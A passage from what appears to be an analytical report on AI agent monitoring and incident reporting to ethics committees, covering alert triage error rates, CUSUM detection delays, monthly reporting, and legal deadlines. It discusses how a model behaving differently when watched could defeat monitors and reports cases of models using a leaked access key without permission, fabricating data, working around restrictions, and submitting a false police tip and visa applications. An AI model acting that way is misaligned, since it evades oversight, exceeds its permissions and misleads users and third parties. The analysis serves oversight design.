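| Monitor raises an alert | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Triage passes the alert upward | 7.2 | About 10 | 42% |

The monitor flags only one harmless run in a thousand, yet more than 99% of its alerts are false. After triage, about 17 items go to the committee, which is a reasonable workload, and about seven of them are serious. But about three serious runs never reach the committee, and its members could not tell this from the items they receive.

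The monitor misses one serious run a month, and triage discards another 1.8. Perfect triage would therefore get 1.8 more serious runs to the committee each month, while a perfect monitor would add only 0.8, because triage would still discard some of the extra runs flagged.

Making the monitor more sensitive can greatly increase the work of reviewing alerts. At 15 minutes each, the original 1,009 alerts take one person a little over eight hours a day. If engineers adjust the monitor to catch 99% of serious runs, but it then flags 1% of harmless ones, it produces about 10,000 alerts a month, enough to occupy ten people full time. If triage stays as accurate as before, which is doubtful with so many more alerts, the committee receives 108 items a month instead of 17, but these include less than one additional serious run.

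Random checks catch few of the serious cases that triage or the monitor misses. Triage rejects about 992 alerts a month, and re-examining a random 100 of them each month will turn up a serious one about once every five or six months. Checking runs that the monitor never flagged will find almost nothing, since only about one in a million is serious. Planting known cases and counting how many get through works better, and OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The federal practices also call for organisations to validate their monitors.

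The calculation treats errors as independent, which can make the result look better or worse than it is. Suppose all ten serious runs have the same cause, such as a gap in a network filter, and each has a 72% chance of reaching the committee. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten would go missing would be about three in a million, so the committee would almost certainly learn of the gap. But runs with the same cause tend to look alike, and an engineer who dismisses the first as a harmless glitch will probably dismiss the other nine too.

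### Fewer false alarms, longer delays

The calculation so far leaves out how long a monitor often has to watch a system before it can tell a real change from chance. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection, and a standard method for it is CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

CUSUM keeps a running score. For each new observation x, the monitor compares p₁(x), the probability of seeing x if the behaviour has changed, with p₀(x), its probability if the behaviour is still normal. It then updates the score:

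new score = max(0, old score + ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x)))

The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. While behaviour is normal, the score tends to fall back to zero, and only an unlucky series of observations causes a false alarm. On average, at least eʰ observations pass between false alarms, so engineers can set h to ln T to average no more than one false alarm in T observations.

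After a change, the score rises by an average of D per observation. D is the amount of information that each observation gives about the change, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The delay is roughly the height of the threshold divided by the speed of the climb:

delay ≈ ln(T) / D

At 0.1 nats, a typical observation multiplies the odds that something has changed by about 1.1. If engineers accept one false alarm per 1,000 observations, the delay is about 6.9 / 0.1, or 69 observations. If they accept only one per 1,000,000, it is about 138. The formula is approximate and works best when false alarms are rare. The mathematician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, under that condition, no other method can have a much shorter worst-case delay.

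Cutting false alarms a thousandfold therefore only doubles the delay. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the agent does in the meantime. If an agent does 20 runs a day and sends one false form per run, detection takes about a week under the stricter setting instead of three and a half days, and the agent sends 69 more false forms.

Engineers can avoid the trade-off by collecting better information. If more detailed logs raise D from 0.1 to 0.2 nats, the stricter setting also takes about 69 observations, half as many as before, with no increase in false alarms.

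When only a few runs go wrong, each run gives almost no evidence of whether something has changed. In the example of a million runs, the ten serious ones add nine alerts to a background of about 1,000, and that total typically varies by about 32 by chance. Someone who watches only the total will not notice the extra nine, so a person or another program has to read each alert.

### Behaviour the monitor was not built for

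The formula assumes that engineers know what both normal behaviour and misbehaviour look like. The second part of that assumption fails for new kinds of behaviour. Suppose engineers build a monitor to detect agents stealing data, but the agents start leaving notes for one another in a shared folder. If this looks more like ordinary work than data theft, the score will fall on average, and the monitor will raise an alarm only by chance, however long it runs.

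A new model or tool can change normal behaviour enough that it looks suspicious until engineers recalibrate the monitor. If the agents have already begun to misbehave, recalibrating on recent data may teach the monitor that the misbehaviour is normal.

CUSUM also needs a change that lasts. An agent that does its damage in a single run does not provide 69 observations. In such cases, only a control that blocks the action, or a very clear signal from that one run, is fast enough.

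The hardest case is an agent that behaves differently because it is being monitored. OpenAI has three tiers for the risk of losing control of a model, most of which it describes as exploratory. At the second, a model can reliably evade many methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the third, monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion or rule it out. Such a model could push D in the formula towards zero, and the delay would then grow without limit.

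Engineers can reduce these problems by having monitors look for any departure from normal activity as well as for known misbehaviour. This will produce more false alarms, because agents do many unusual things for good reasons. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise companies to test their controls with both people and AI systems before relying on those controls. People may be slower, but they are less likely to share the blind spots of a monitor built on a model similar to the one it watches.

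### Who should set the thresholds

Engineers have the strongest practical case for setting alert thresholds, because they know the system and can adjust a monitor the same day it starts to misfire. But they also have to respond to the alerts, and a true alert may stop a project they are working on.

Suppose a second look at a rejected alert costs $2,000 in staff time, and missing a serious case costs $1 million on average. The second look is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is serious is above 2,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.2%. In the example of a million runs, 1.8 of the 992 rejected alerts were serious, or 0.18%. This is slightly below the threshold, so staff were right to leave them. If a missed case costs $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and all of the rejected alerts should get a second look.

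An ethics committee is better placed than engineers or the company to judge how bad a missed case would be for other people. Engineers have no special knowledge of this, and the company does not bear all of the harm. Committee members probably shouldn't choose a monitor's numerical settings, but they can decide how many missed serious cases and how many false alarms to accept. They can also require engineers to get their agreement before making a monitor less sensitive, and can ask for the results of tests with planted cases.

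Governments could set thresholds too. This would make companies easier to compare, although rules for such a new technology may go out of date quickly. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a compromise in which AI providers define in advance which events count as incidents, then promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. Defining incidents beforehand makes it harder for a company to change the criteria once it has something embarrassing to report. It could still choose lenient criteria at the start, so someone outside the company should review them. The independent external auditors that the federal practices recommend could do this.

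### The case for counting near misses

Near misses are useful mainly because they are more common than incidents. Suppose a company averages one control incident every ten months and three near misses a month, and a faulty update then doubles both rates. Over the next three months, the company should expect 0.6 incidents instead of 0.3, and 18 near misses instead of nine. Nobody could learn much from the incidents, but 18 near misses would be a clear warning.

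Hoefer argues that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. Over time, near misses can also help show which safeguards catch problems. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends extending incident reporting to near misses and encouraging companies to report early and candidly.

Counting anomalies takes work, and the totals are easy to misread. A rise may mean agents are behaving worse, the company is running more of them, or staff have become better at reporting. The committee therefore needs to see the number of runs and any changes to the monitors alongside the count. Blocked actions also reveal only behaviour that the controls already recognise.

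Staff may also be tempted to grade an awkward incident as a near miss, especially if near misses can wait for the monthly report. A committee can discourage this by asking for a short description of each near miss, or of a random sample if there are too many.

Companies also have a legal reason to be cautious. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A near miss usually harms nobody, so it is less likely to lead to a lawsuit by itself. But if the same weakness later causes damage, the earlier report could show that the company already knew about it.

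## Monthly reports: what they carry and what they miss

A monthly report can cover the many small events that nobody would send an alert about. But the news is typically about three weeks old when it arrives, and can be five. Monthly reports are therefore much better suited to slow problems, such as a gradual rise in near misses, than to fast ones.

### OpenAI's design of 2023

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, shows what such a report might look like. OpenAI gave a specialist Preparedness team the job of writing a monthly report and sending it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), management and the board. The report was to cover:

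- a scorecard of risk levels, based on tests of the models and information about misuse
- kinds of catastrophic risk that the company was not yet tracking
- whether the definitions of the risk levels still made sense
- forecasts of how the risks might change, with early warnings where needed
- possible protective measures.

The scorecard had rows for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for persuasion and for model autonomy. Staff rated each risk low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if every risk was medium or lower with safeguards, and could develop it further only if every risk was high or lower. A single changed rating in a monthly report could therefore hold up a release.

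The SAG's chair, management or the board could change the reporting schedule "as needed", and the framework set no minimum frequency. The board could therefore ask for weekly reports in a dangerous period, but management could also make reports less frequent.

OpenAI illustrated the process with two scenarios. In the first, the monthly report raises a newly trained model's rating for persuasion to high. The SAG's chair accepts the evidence, and the company holds back the model until safeguards reduce the risk to medium. In the second, the team discovers a better way to prompt models and forecasts that the cybersecurity risk will become critical within six months. It puts the forecast in its report and asks the SAG to deal with it urgently. The company then halts development of the model until it has adequate safeguards.

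Both scenarios are about what a model could do, not something it has already done. Even in the urgent one, waiting for the next monthly report would have left the company almost five months to act. In both, management accepts the SAG's advice and the board lets the decision stand, so no conflict arises.

This design was less suited to reporting incidents, such as an agent escaping from a test environment. Staff could have treated an escape as evidence about the model's autonomy, but the list of contents had no separate place for incidents.

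### How the monthly report disappeared

The April 2025 version of the framework has no monthly report. OpenAI listed twelve key changes in an appendix, including a decision to give safety drills less priority, but did not mention dropping the report.

The new version relies on reports about particular releases. Before a release, staff send the SAG a Capabilities Report with the results of their tests. If the model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, they also prepare a Safeguards Report on how well those work. The timing of these reports depends on the company's release plans, though a company that releases models often might produce them about as often as the old monthly ones. The framework does not require either report when a model misbehaves in internal testing. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they are failing, but sets no schedule for telling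 the SAG or the board.

The 2023 version also stated that the board would receive appropriate documents without having to ask. The 2025 version omits this wording, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can still require reports, so it could bring back the monthly report and may have done so privately.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 did not restore the report either. It commits OpenAI to deciding every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and to assessing the framework itself at least once a year. OpenAI can skip an update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. These reviews keep the documents up to date but are too infrequent to keep a committee informed about incidents.

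OpenAI is now replacing the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company said in August that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI still applied the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said that a framework for such practices was still in progress. The timing of this documentation would again depend on the company's projects rather than a fixed schedule.

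If OpenAI brings back a monthly report, it will have to decide who writes it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. In both accounts, senior staff in different teams now cover areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Her office could combine their contributions, but someone would need to be assigned to do it.

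### California's three-monthly summaries

California law requires regular reports, but they go to the state, not to a committee. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (TFAIA, or SB 53) requires large developers of frontier models to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing.

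The focus on internal use is valuable because a model can do damage before its developer releases it. But the summaries cover assessments of catastrophic risk, and the threshold for a catastrophe is high. OpenAI's framework sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A developer could probably comply without mentioning an agent that had spent weeks filing false forms with a city.

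The law does not require developers to send these summaries to their own ethics committees. Sending them would take almost no extra work, since staff have already written them.

### How long news waits

Suppose a committee receives a report every T days, and staff need c days after the end of each period to write, check and send it. If staff notice an event at a random time, it waits between zero and T days for the period to close, and then another c days:

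average wait = T/2 + c

longest wait = T + c

With a 30-day cycle and five days of preparation, the average wait is 20 days and the longest is 35. Any delay in detection and the time until the members meet add to this. OpenAI's new monitoring aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which is almost a thousand times faster than the 20-day average for a monthly report.

Many episodes will be over before the period even closes. If an episode lasts L days, and L is less than T, it ends in time only if it starts in the first T − L days of the period. The probability of this is:

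1 − L/T

For a six-day episode and a 30-day cycle, this comes to 80%. The members then wait five more days for the report. The episode will still be going on when the report arrives only if it began on the last day of the period, a one-in-30 chance.

| Reporting cycle | Average wait | Longest wait | Six-day episodes that end before the period closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 8.5 days | 12 days | 14% |
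| 14 days | 12 days | 19 days | 57% |
| 30 days | 20 days | 35 days | 80% |
| 90 days | 50 days | 95 days | 93% |

*All rows assume five days of preparation.*

Cutting a day from preparation time saves a full day for every item, twice the average saving from shortening the reporting cycle by a day. Preparation makes up more than half of the average wait for a weekly report, so a company that wants news faster than weekly reports provide it should first try to write them more quickly. However, rushed reports may contain more mistakes, and members have limited time to read.

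The formulas assume that events are spread evenly over the period, but they may cluster in the busy weeks before a release. Staff also have some control over when they grade events. If an engineer notices something awkward on 30 March but does not grade it until 1 April, it can miss the March report, and members will not read about it until May. A committee can prevent this by asking for a list of alerts that staff have not yet graded.

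### What regular reports do better than alerts

Monthly counts can reveal trends that no single alert shows, provided members also see the number of runs, as in this invented example:

| Month | Anomalies | Runs | Anomalies per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 12 | 200,000 | 6 |
| April | 18 | 450,000 | 4 |
| May | 21 | 300,000 | 7 |

Anomalies increased by half in April, but the rate fell by a third because the company ran its agents much more. In May there were 21 anomalies, only three more than in April, but the rate rose by 75%. At April's rate, there would have been about 12. Chance could explain some of the difference with numbers this small, so members should ask what changed in May before concluding that the agents are behaving worse.

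A monthly report can also bring together near misses that staff have dealt with separately. Suppose agents in five teams each try once to reach the same outside server, and a filter blocks them. Each team's engineer sees one harmless event and closes the case. Anyone who sorts the month's near misses by destination will see all five attempts, and may find that the agents share a faulty instruction.

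Regular reports are useful even when nothing has gone wrong, because they show that the committee is still connected to the people who would tell it. If members receive only urgent alerts, they can't easily distinguish a quiet period from a broken channel. Suppose a working channel delivers an average of one alert every two months, at random times, and there is a 5% chance that it has broken, perhaps because the person who forwarded the alerts has left. A working channel would produce six months of silence only about 5% of the time, or e⁻³. After six silent months, the probabilities to compare are therefore:

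channel broken: 5% × 100% = 5%

channel working, but no alerts: 95% × 5% ≈ 4.7%

The members should now think it slightly more likely than not that the channel has broken. With a monthly report, they would have noticed a break within days of the first missed report, even if that report would have contained only zeros.

A punctual report doesn't prove that the monitors work, because staff can report zeros every month from a monitor that detects nothing. Members still need the results of planted cases to check whether the monitors work.

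### How a summary hides a single event

Staff who condense a month of events into a few pages have to leave out most of the detail. Suppose they log 40 minor anomalies, down from 41 the month before. In 39 of these an agent opened the wrong web page, and in the other an agent edited the log of its own actions. The engineer on duty graded the edit as minor because the agent had changed only one line and nothing had stopped working. The committee members see only that minor anomalies have fallen slightly, so they don't ask about the edited log.

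Better grading would not help if the report gave only an average. If the engineer had given the edited log a 5 on a five-point scale and the other events a 1, the average severity would have been 1.1.

Details can also get lost as a report passes through several people. If a team leader, a safety manager and an editor each have a 70% chance of keeping an odd detail, it reaches the committee only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). This can happen without anyone trying to hide anything, since each may just want a shorter report.

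OpenAI's 2023 scorecard did not use averages, because staff were supposed to test for the worst case they knew of. But its four rating levels were too few to show gradual change. A model that doubled the speed of a hacker's work and one that made it five times faster could both be rated medium for cybersecurity, as long as neither could carry out the hardest parts of an attack without human help.

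The monthly report could give one line to each event that gets through triage. This would work better than sending members every log, because they could not read them all. In the earlier example of a million runs a month, about 17 events got through triage, so the list would fit on a page. Members could then ask for the full record of anything that looked strange.

### What banks have managed in a decade

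Banks have worked on a similar problem for much longer. In the financial crisis of 2007–2009, many large banks could not quickly work out how much they stood to lose. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, responded with principles known as BCBS 239. Eleven of them apply to banks and cover governance, data systems and the quality of risk reports.

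Under the principle on frequency, a bank's board and senior managers should set the reporting schedule according to how quickly a risk can change, and should receive reports more often in a crisis. By this standard, monthly reports alone are too infrequent for AI agents that can break into another company over a weekend.

In the latest count, from 2023, only two of 31 globally important banks fully complied with the principles, according to GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers. No principle was fully in place at every bank. GARP also cites figures from the accounting firm PwC showing that the average score rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022, on a scale from 1 to 4. The consultancy Forvis Mazars (2024) notes that average ratings for timeliness and for the accuracy and clarity of reports fell over the same period.

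The Basel Committee (2023) concluded that every bank had more work to do to reach or maintain full compliance. Its newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) discusses the remaining difficulties but does not update the count.

A bank that falls short of full compliance may still send its directors useful reports. Large banks also have to combine data from many countries and old computer systems, which could be harder than anything an AI developer faces. But banks have supervisors who check their reporting, and they can measure most losses in money, while AI companies have no agreed scale for the severity of an anomaly. If most banks still fall short after ten years, a committee shouldn't assume that an AI company's monthly report is complete just because it arrives on time.

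### What to put in a monthly report

A committee could reasonably ask for the following:

| Contents | Why members need it |
|---|---|
| Number of runs of each model, and a list of systems without monitoring | To calculate rates and find blind spots |
| Changes to models, monitors and grading rules | To tell worse behaviour from better detection |
| Anomalies, near misses and control incidents over the past 12 months | To see trends |
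| One line on each event that got through triage, with the dates it happened and staff noticed it | To ask about single events and measure delays |
| A random sample of rejected alerts, and a list of ungraded ones | To check triage and find late items |
| Near misses grouped by cause | To find repeated weaknesses |
| Results of planted test cases | To check that monitors and triage work |
| Forecasts of new capabilities, and plans for risky tests | To give advice before the work starts |
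| Earlier recommendations and management's response | To see whether anyone acted on them |

OpenAI's 2023 design included forecasts and possible protective measures, but not the number of runs or a list of individual events.

The list of unmonitored systems is easy to forget, because those systems produce no alerts to count. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A monthly report based only on monitored systems could have left that model out. If the report had also listed the unmonitored systems, a committee member might at least have asked why the model was not being monitored.

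## Immediate reports: triggers, deadlines and when the clock starts

Laws in California, New York and the European Union set deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days for immediate reports to governments. None of these deadlines covers reports to a company's own ethics committee. They also start only after someone has noticed the event, and noticing it can take much longer than writing the report.

### The parts of a reporting rule

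A complete reporting rule specifies what triggers a report, who receives it, when it is due, when the clock starts, what the report must contain at minimum and what happens next. If the rule omits any of these, staff have to improvise it during an emergency.

Either harm or behaviour can trigger an immediate report. Staff can usually agree on whether someone has been hurt, but a report triggered by harm comes too late to prevent it. A trigger based on behaviour, such as an agent acting on a live system outside its limits, can prompt a report before anyone is hurt. It will also produce more reports about events that turn out not to matter, a problem familiar from drug trials.

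Immediate reports should go to a person on duty, with a deputy, because a message sent to a committee's shared mailbox on a Friday night may go unread until Monday.

If a report is due quickly, its minimum content needs to be short. California's law requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. An engineer could write this in half an hour. The EU's code of practice also calls for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which can take weeks, so it provides for follow-up reports after the first.

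*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, treats the action taken after a report as part of the system's design. Without a follow-up, a hurried first report may be the only one the recipient gets.

### OpenAI's fast track

The 2023 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contained an internal rule of this kind. If a severe risk developed rapidly, the Preparedness team could ask the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to process its report urgently. OpenAI gave the example of a change in its understanding of a model's safety. The SAG's chair was also supposed to coordinate with the company's leadership on any immediate reaction.

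The chair then sent the case to the leadership for a decision, as usual, with a draft of possible next steps, and shared it with the board. Leaders could act without the SAG, so nobody had to leave a dangerous model running while the group met.

The fast track had a trigger and a recipient but no deadline in hours or days, so it didn't define when a clock would start. The Preparedness team "can request" it, so the team could also decide not to. An engineer elsewhere in the company who was worried about an agent would presumably have had to persuade the team to request it.

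This flexibility suited OpenAI's example of a danger forecast six months ahead. It is less suitable when an agent escapes its test environment at two in the morning and staff need to know whom to call and how soon. The framework's yearly safety drills could have shown how long the process took in practice.

### What the law requires

The main external rules and demands are as follows:

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
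|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| SB 53, urgent cases | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovering the risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred |
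| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incident involving the model | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from learning of the model's involvement |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days from learning of the incident |
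| OpenAI's disclosure framework of September 2026 (voluntary) | Misaligned behaviour by a model | The public | Depends on how much investigation the case needs |
| White House task force's demand of October 2026 | Any incident involving a company's models | Affected organisations, the government and the public | "Immediately", with no stated starting point |

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent filing false forms with a city every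 night would probably not meet any of the four definitions.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but has a much shorter deadline, 72 hours. In the bill the legislature passed in 2025, the clock started when a developer learned of an incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, with agreed changes, her office described the clock as starting when the developer determines that an incident occurred. That can be well after the developer first reasonably believes one did.

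In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline is longer for a death than for a cybersecurity breach, possibly because a breach can spread while officials wait and it often takes time to establish whether a model contributed to a death.

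The code also has the most detailed follow-up reporting. The company sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If an incident takes ten weeks to resolve after the first report, the AI Office should receive at least two intermediate reports and a final one.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Its deadlines resemble the code's, and a company can send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The high-risk rules on which Article 73 depends now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, after an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Organisations that only use such a system will have to inform its provider immediately if they identify a serious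 incident, so the rules will also matter to ethics committees outside the AI industry.

The United States has no comparable federal statute. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, describes a bill called FRONTIER that would combine incident reporting with independent audits and an emergency authority. The bill would also override state law on three functions, so it could change the American half of the table.

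### Voluntary disclosure and the White House's demand

OpenAI's disclosure framework goes further than the laws in one respect, because a case can qualify without harm or a repeated pattern. According to 澎湃新闻's *OpenAI调整安全问题披露机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company used to wait until it had several cases to publish together or a new model to release. It now intends to publish cases sooner, even if it has not fully explained the behaviour or found a complete remedy.

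Any OpenAI employee can ask the safety and alignment teams to investigate a case and consider publishing it. Staff then classify the case as ready to disclose, a small investigation or a large one. Cases that involve other organisations or complicated security problems can take longer, and OpenAI may delay publication for security reasons. The security exception is reasonable because a report could reveal an unrepaired flaw, but it means the most serious cases may well take the longest to be published.

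OpenAI released six reports with the framework, none of them from the large-investigation track. In one case, a user asked a model a routine question about a Californian county's revenue. The model found an exposed access key in a public code repository and used it without permission. When it still could not get the data, it made up figures and attributed them to the source the user had named. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the framework as a new process for reporting safety issues internally. But 澎湃新闻's account of the process mentions neither the SAG nor the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so it is unclear whether either would hear of a case before the public did.

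AI developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information with one another on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The threats covered involve unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, so an agent that misbehaves without anyone attacking it would not fit easily into that category, though it might reveal a vulnerability or a worrying capability.

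The White House made its demand on 9 October 2026 through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that it told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The task force called this "not optional", but its statement mentioned no penalties or means of enforcement. It also did not define an incident, so a company that took the demand literally might report thousands of trivial anomalies, while another might report almost nothing.

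According to Hoefer, the task force has since put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

### Who has to tell the committee

None of the rules in the table sets a deadline for a company to tell its own ethics committee about an incident, so a developer could meet every legal deadline while its committee learned of the incident from the news.

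Some rules come close to requiring prompt reports to an internal oversight body. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns, and to share those concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A quarterly summary is far too slow for an incident, but it does go to people with authority. The EU code asks signatories to make a board committee or another suitable body responsible for overseeing the most serious risks, but lets them decide how quickly that body hears of an incident.

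OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to reporting to outside authorities "within the required deadlines". OpenAI plans to use the findings of its own investigation to assess whether an incident is reportable, so several teams will normally know about an incident before any authority does. OpenAI could easily tell the SSC at that stage.

A committee needs its own trigger for immediate reports, set lower than the legal thresholds for external incident reports. A company could copy every external report to its committee with almost no work, but the legal thresholds are so high that the committee would still miss most of the anomalies it could usefully act on.

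### Four places to start the clock

A short deadline can produce a later report than a long one if its clock starts later. Suppose an agent copies an internal file to a public server on 1 June. A monitor flags the transfer on 11 June, an engineer reads the alert on 13 June and thinks it is probably real, and an investigation confirms it on 25 June.

| Clock starts with | Date | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
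|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 1 June | 4 June | 16 June |
| The alert | 11 June | 14 June | 26 June |
| A reasonable belief | 13 June | 16 June | 28 June |
| Confirmation | 25 June | 28 June | 10 July |

A 15-day deadline counted from the alert falls on 26 June, two days before a 72-hour deadline counted from confirmation. The company also controls how long its investigation takes, so if the deadline is counted from confirmation, a thorough investigation can delay the report indefinitely without anyone breaking the rule.

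Starting the clock at the event would avoid this, but the company would then have missed the 72-hour deadline a week before the monitor flagged anything. For an internal committee, the alert or a reasonable belief is usually a better starting point, since its members can cope with a few false alarms more easily than a government office can.

### Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic said these actions had minimal real-world impact and considered them much less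 serious than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier that year.

The false police tip is the case with the clearest dates. Anthropic had asked the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions had banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

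The model sent the tip on 18 July. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first heard about the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, and then found that their system had marked it as spam. Detection therefore took 72 days and notification another nine, so detection accounted for almost 90% of the total delay.

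A 24-hour deadline from discovery would have saved only eight of the 81 days, far fewer than a weekly review of the logs:

| Arrangement | Days from the tip to telling the police |
|---|---|
| What happened | 81 |
| 72-hour deadline from discovery | 75 |
| 24-hour deadline from discovery | 73 |
| Weekly review of test logs, with the same nine days to notify | At most 16 |
| Weekly review and a 72-hour deadline | At most 10 |

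The last two rows depend on the reviewer recognising the tip as a problem. That seems likely if the reviewer had been looking for forms sent to live websites, but less likely if the review had covered only attempts to break into systems. The record was in Anthropic's own logs throughout, but the company had no check that would pick it out.

The visa applications show how late detection can allow further incidents. A model sent 20 applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August, according to Curi and colleagues. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October. If someone had found the May application within two months and fixed the test, the 19 in August could have been prevented. No deadline for notifying the department could have prevented them, because all 20 had been submitted before Anthropic's clock started.

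The nine days between finding the tip and telling the police are harder to judge. A report after nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline, if it had applied, but not New York's 72-hour deadline. Anthropic was looking into several kinds of incident and may have wanted to establish the facts before it contacted anyone. But the police could have checked their records for one tip without waiting for the rest of the investigation. The police called the whole delay, including the time it took to find the tip, "unacceptable".

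Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This addresses most of the delay and prevents further cases in the meantime. The classifier Anthropic uses to block escape attempts might not have been enough, because a politely worded form on a public website looks much like ordinary work.

### Making companies look sooner

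A deadline that runs only from discovery can give companies a reason not to look for incidents. A developer that reviews all its logs every week will find more incidents to report than one that never reviews them, though both may be complying with the law.

Under the regulations for HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, the clock for reporting a data breach starts on the first day the organisation knew about the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. An organisation that ignores its logs can therefore miss a deadline without having discovered anything. But there is little agreement on what reasonable diligence involves for AI. A court could probably say that a company should have noticed 20 visa applications, but it would find it harder to say whether the company should have noticed a subtle change in how an agent words its reasoning.

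A company can avoid this argument by setting a deadline for reviewing records as well as one for reporting. If staff or software review every run within R days, and staff must report a finding within D days, the longest delay for an incident that the review recognises is:

longest delay = R + D

A seven-day review followed by a three-day reporting deadline allows a delay of ten days. To cut the delay to five days, the company has to shorten the review, because even reporting immediately afterwards would leave a delay of seven days.

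An ethics committee could put these pieces together in a rule such as this:

| Part | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An agent acts on a live outside system without permission or gets around a control, whether or not it does harm |
| Recipient | The committee member on duty, or a deputy |
| Deadline | 24 hours |
| Clock starts | When a person first reads the alert, or two days after the alert if nobody has read it |
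| Minimum content | What the agent did and when, whether it is still running, and who may be affected |
| Follow-up | A weekly update until the committee closes the case |

The two-day limit prevents an unread alert from delaying the report indefinitely. If staff expect more than a few of these reports a week, the committee should probably narrow the trigger, because members who get used to trivial reports may overlook a serious one.

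### Should early reports have legal protection?

Early reports often contain errors, which adds to the legal risk of writing candidly. So a company's lawyers may advise staff to write less, or to wait until the investigation is over.

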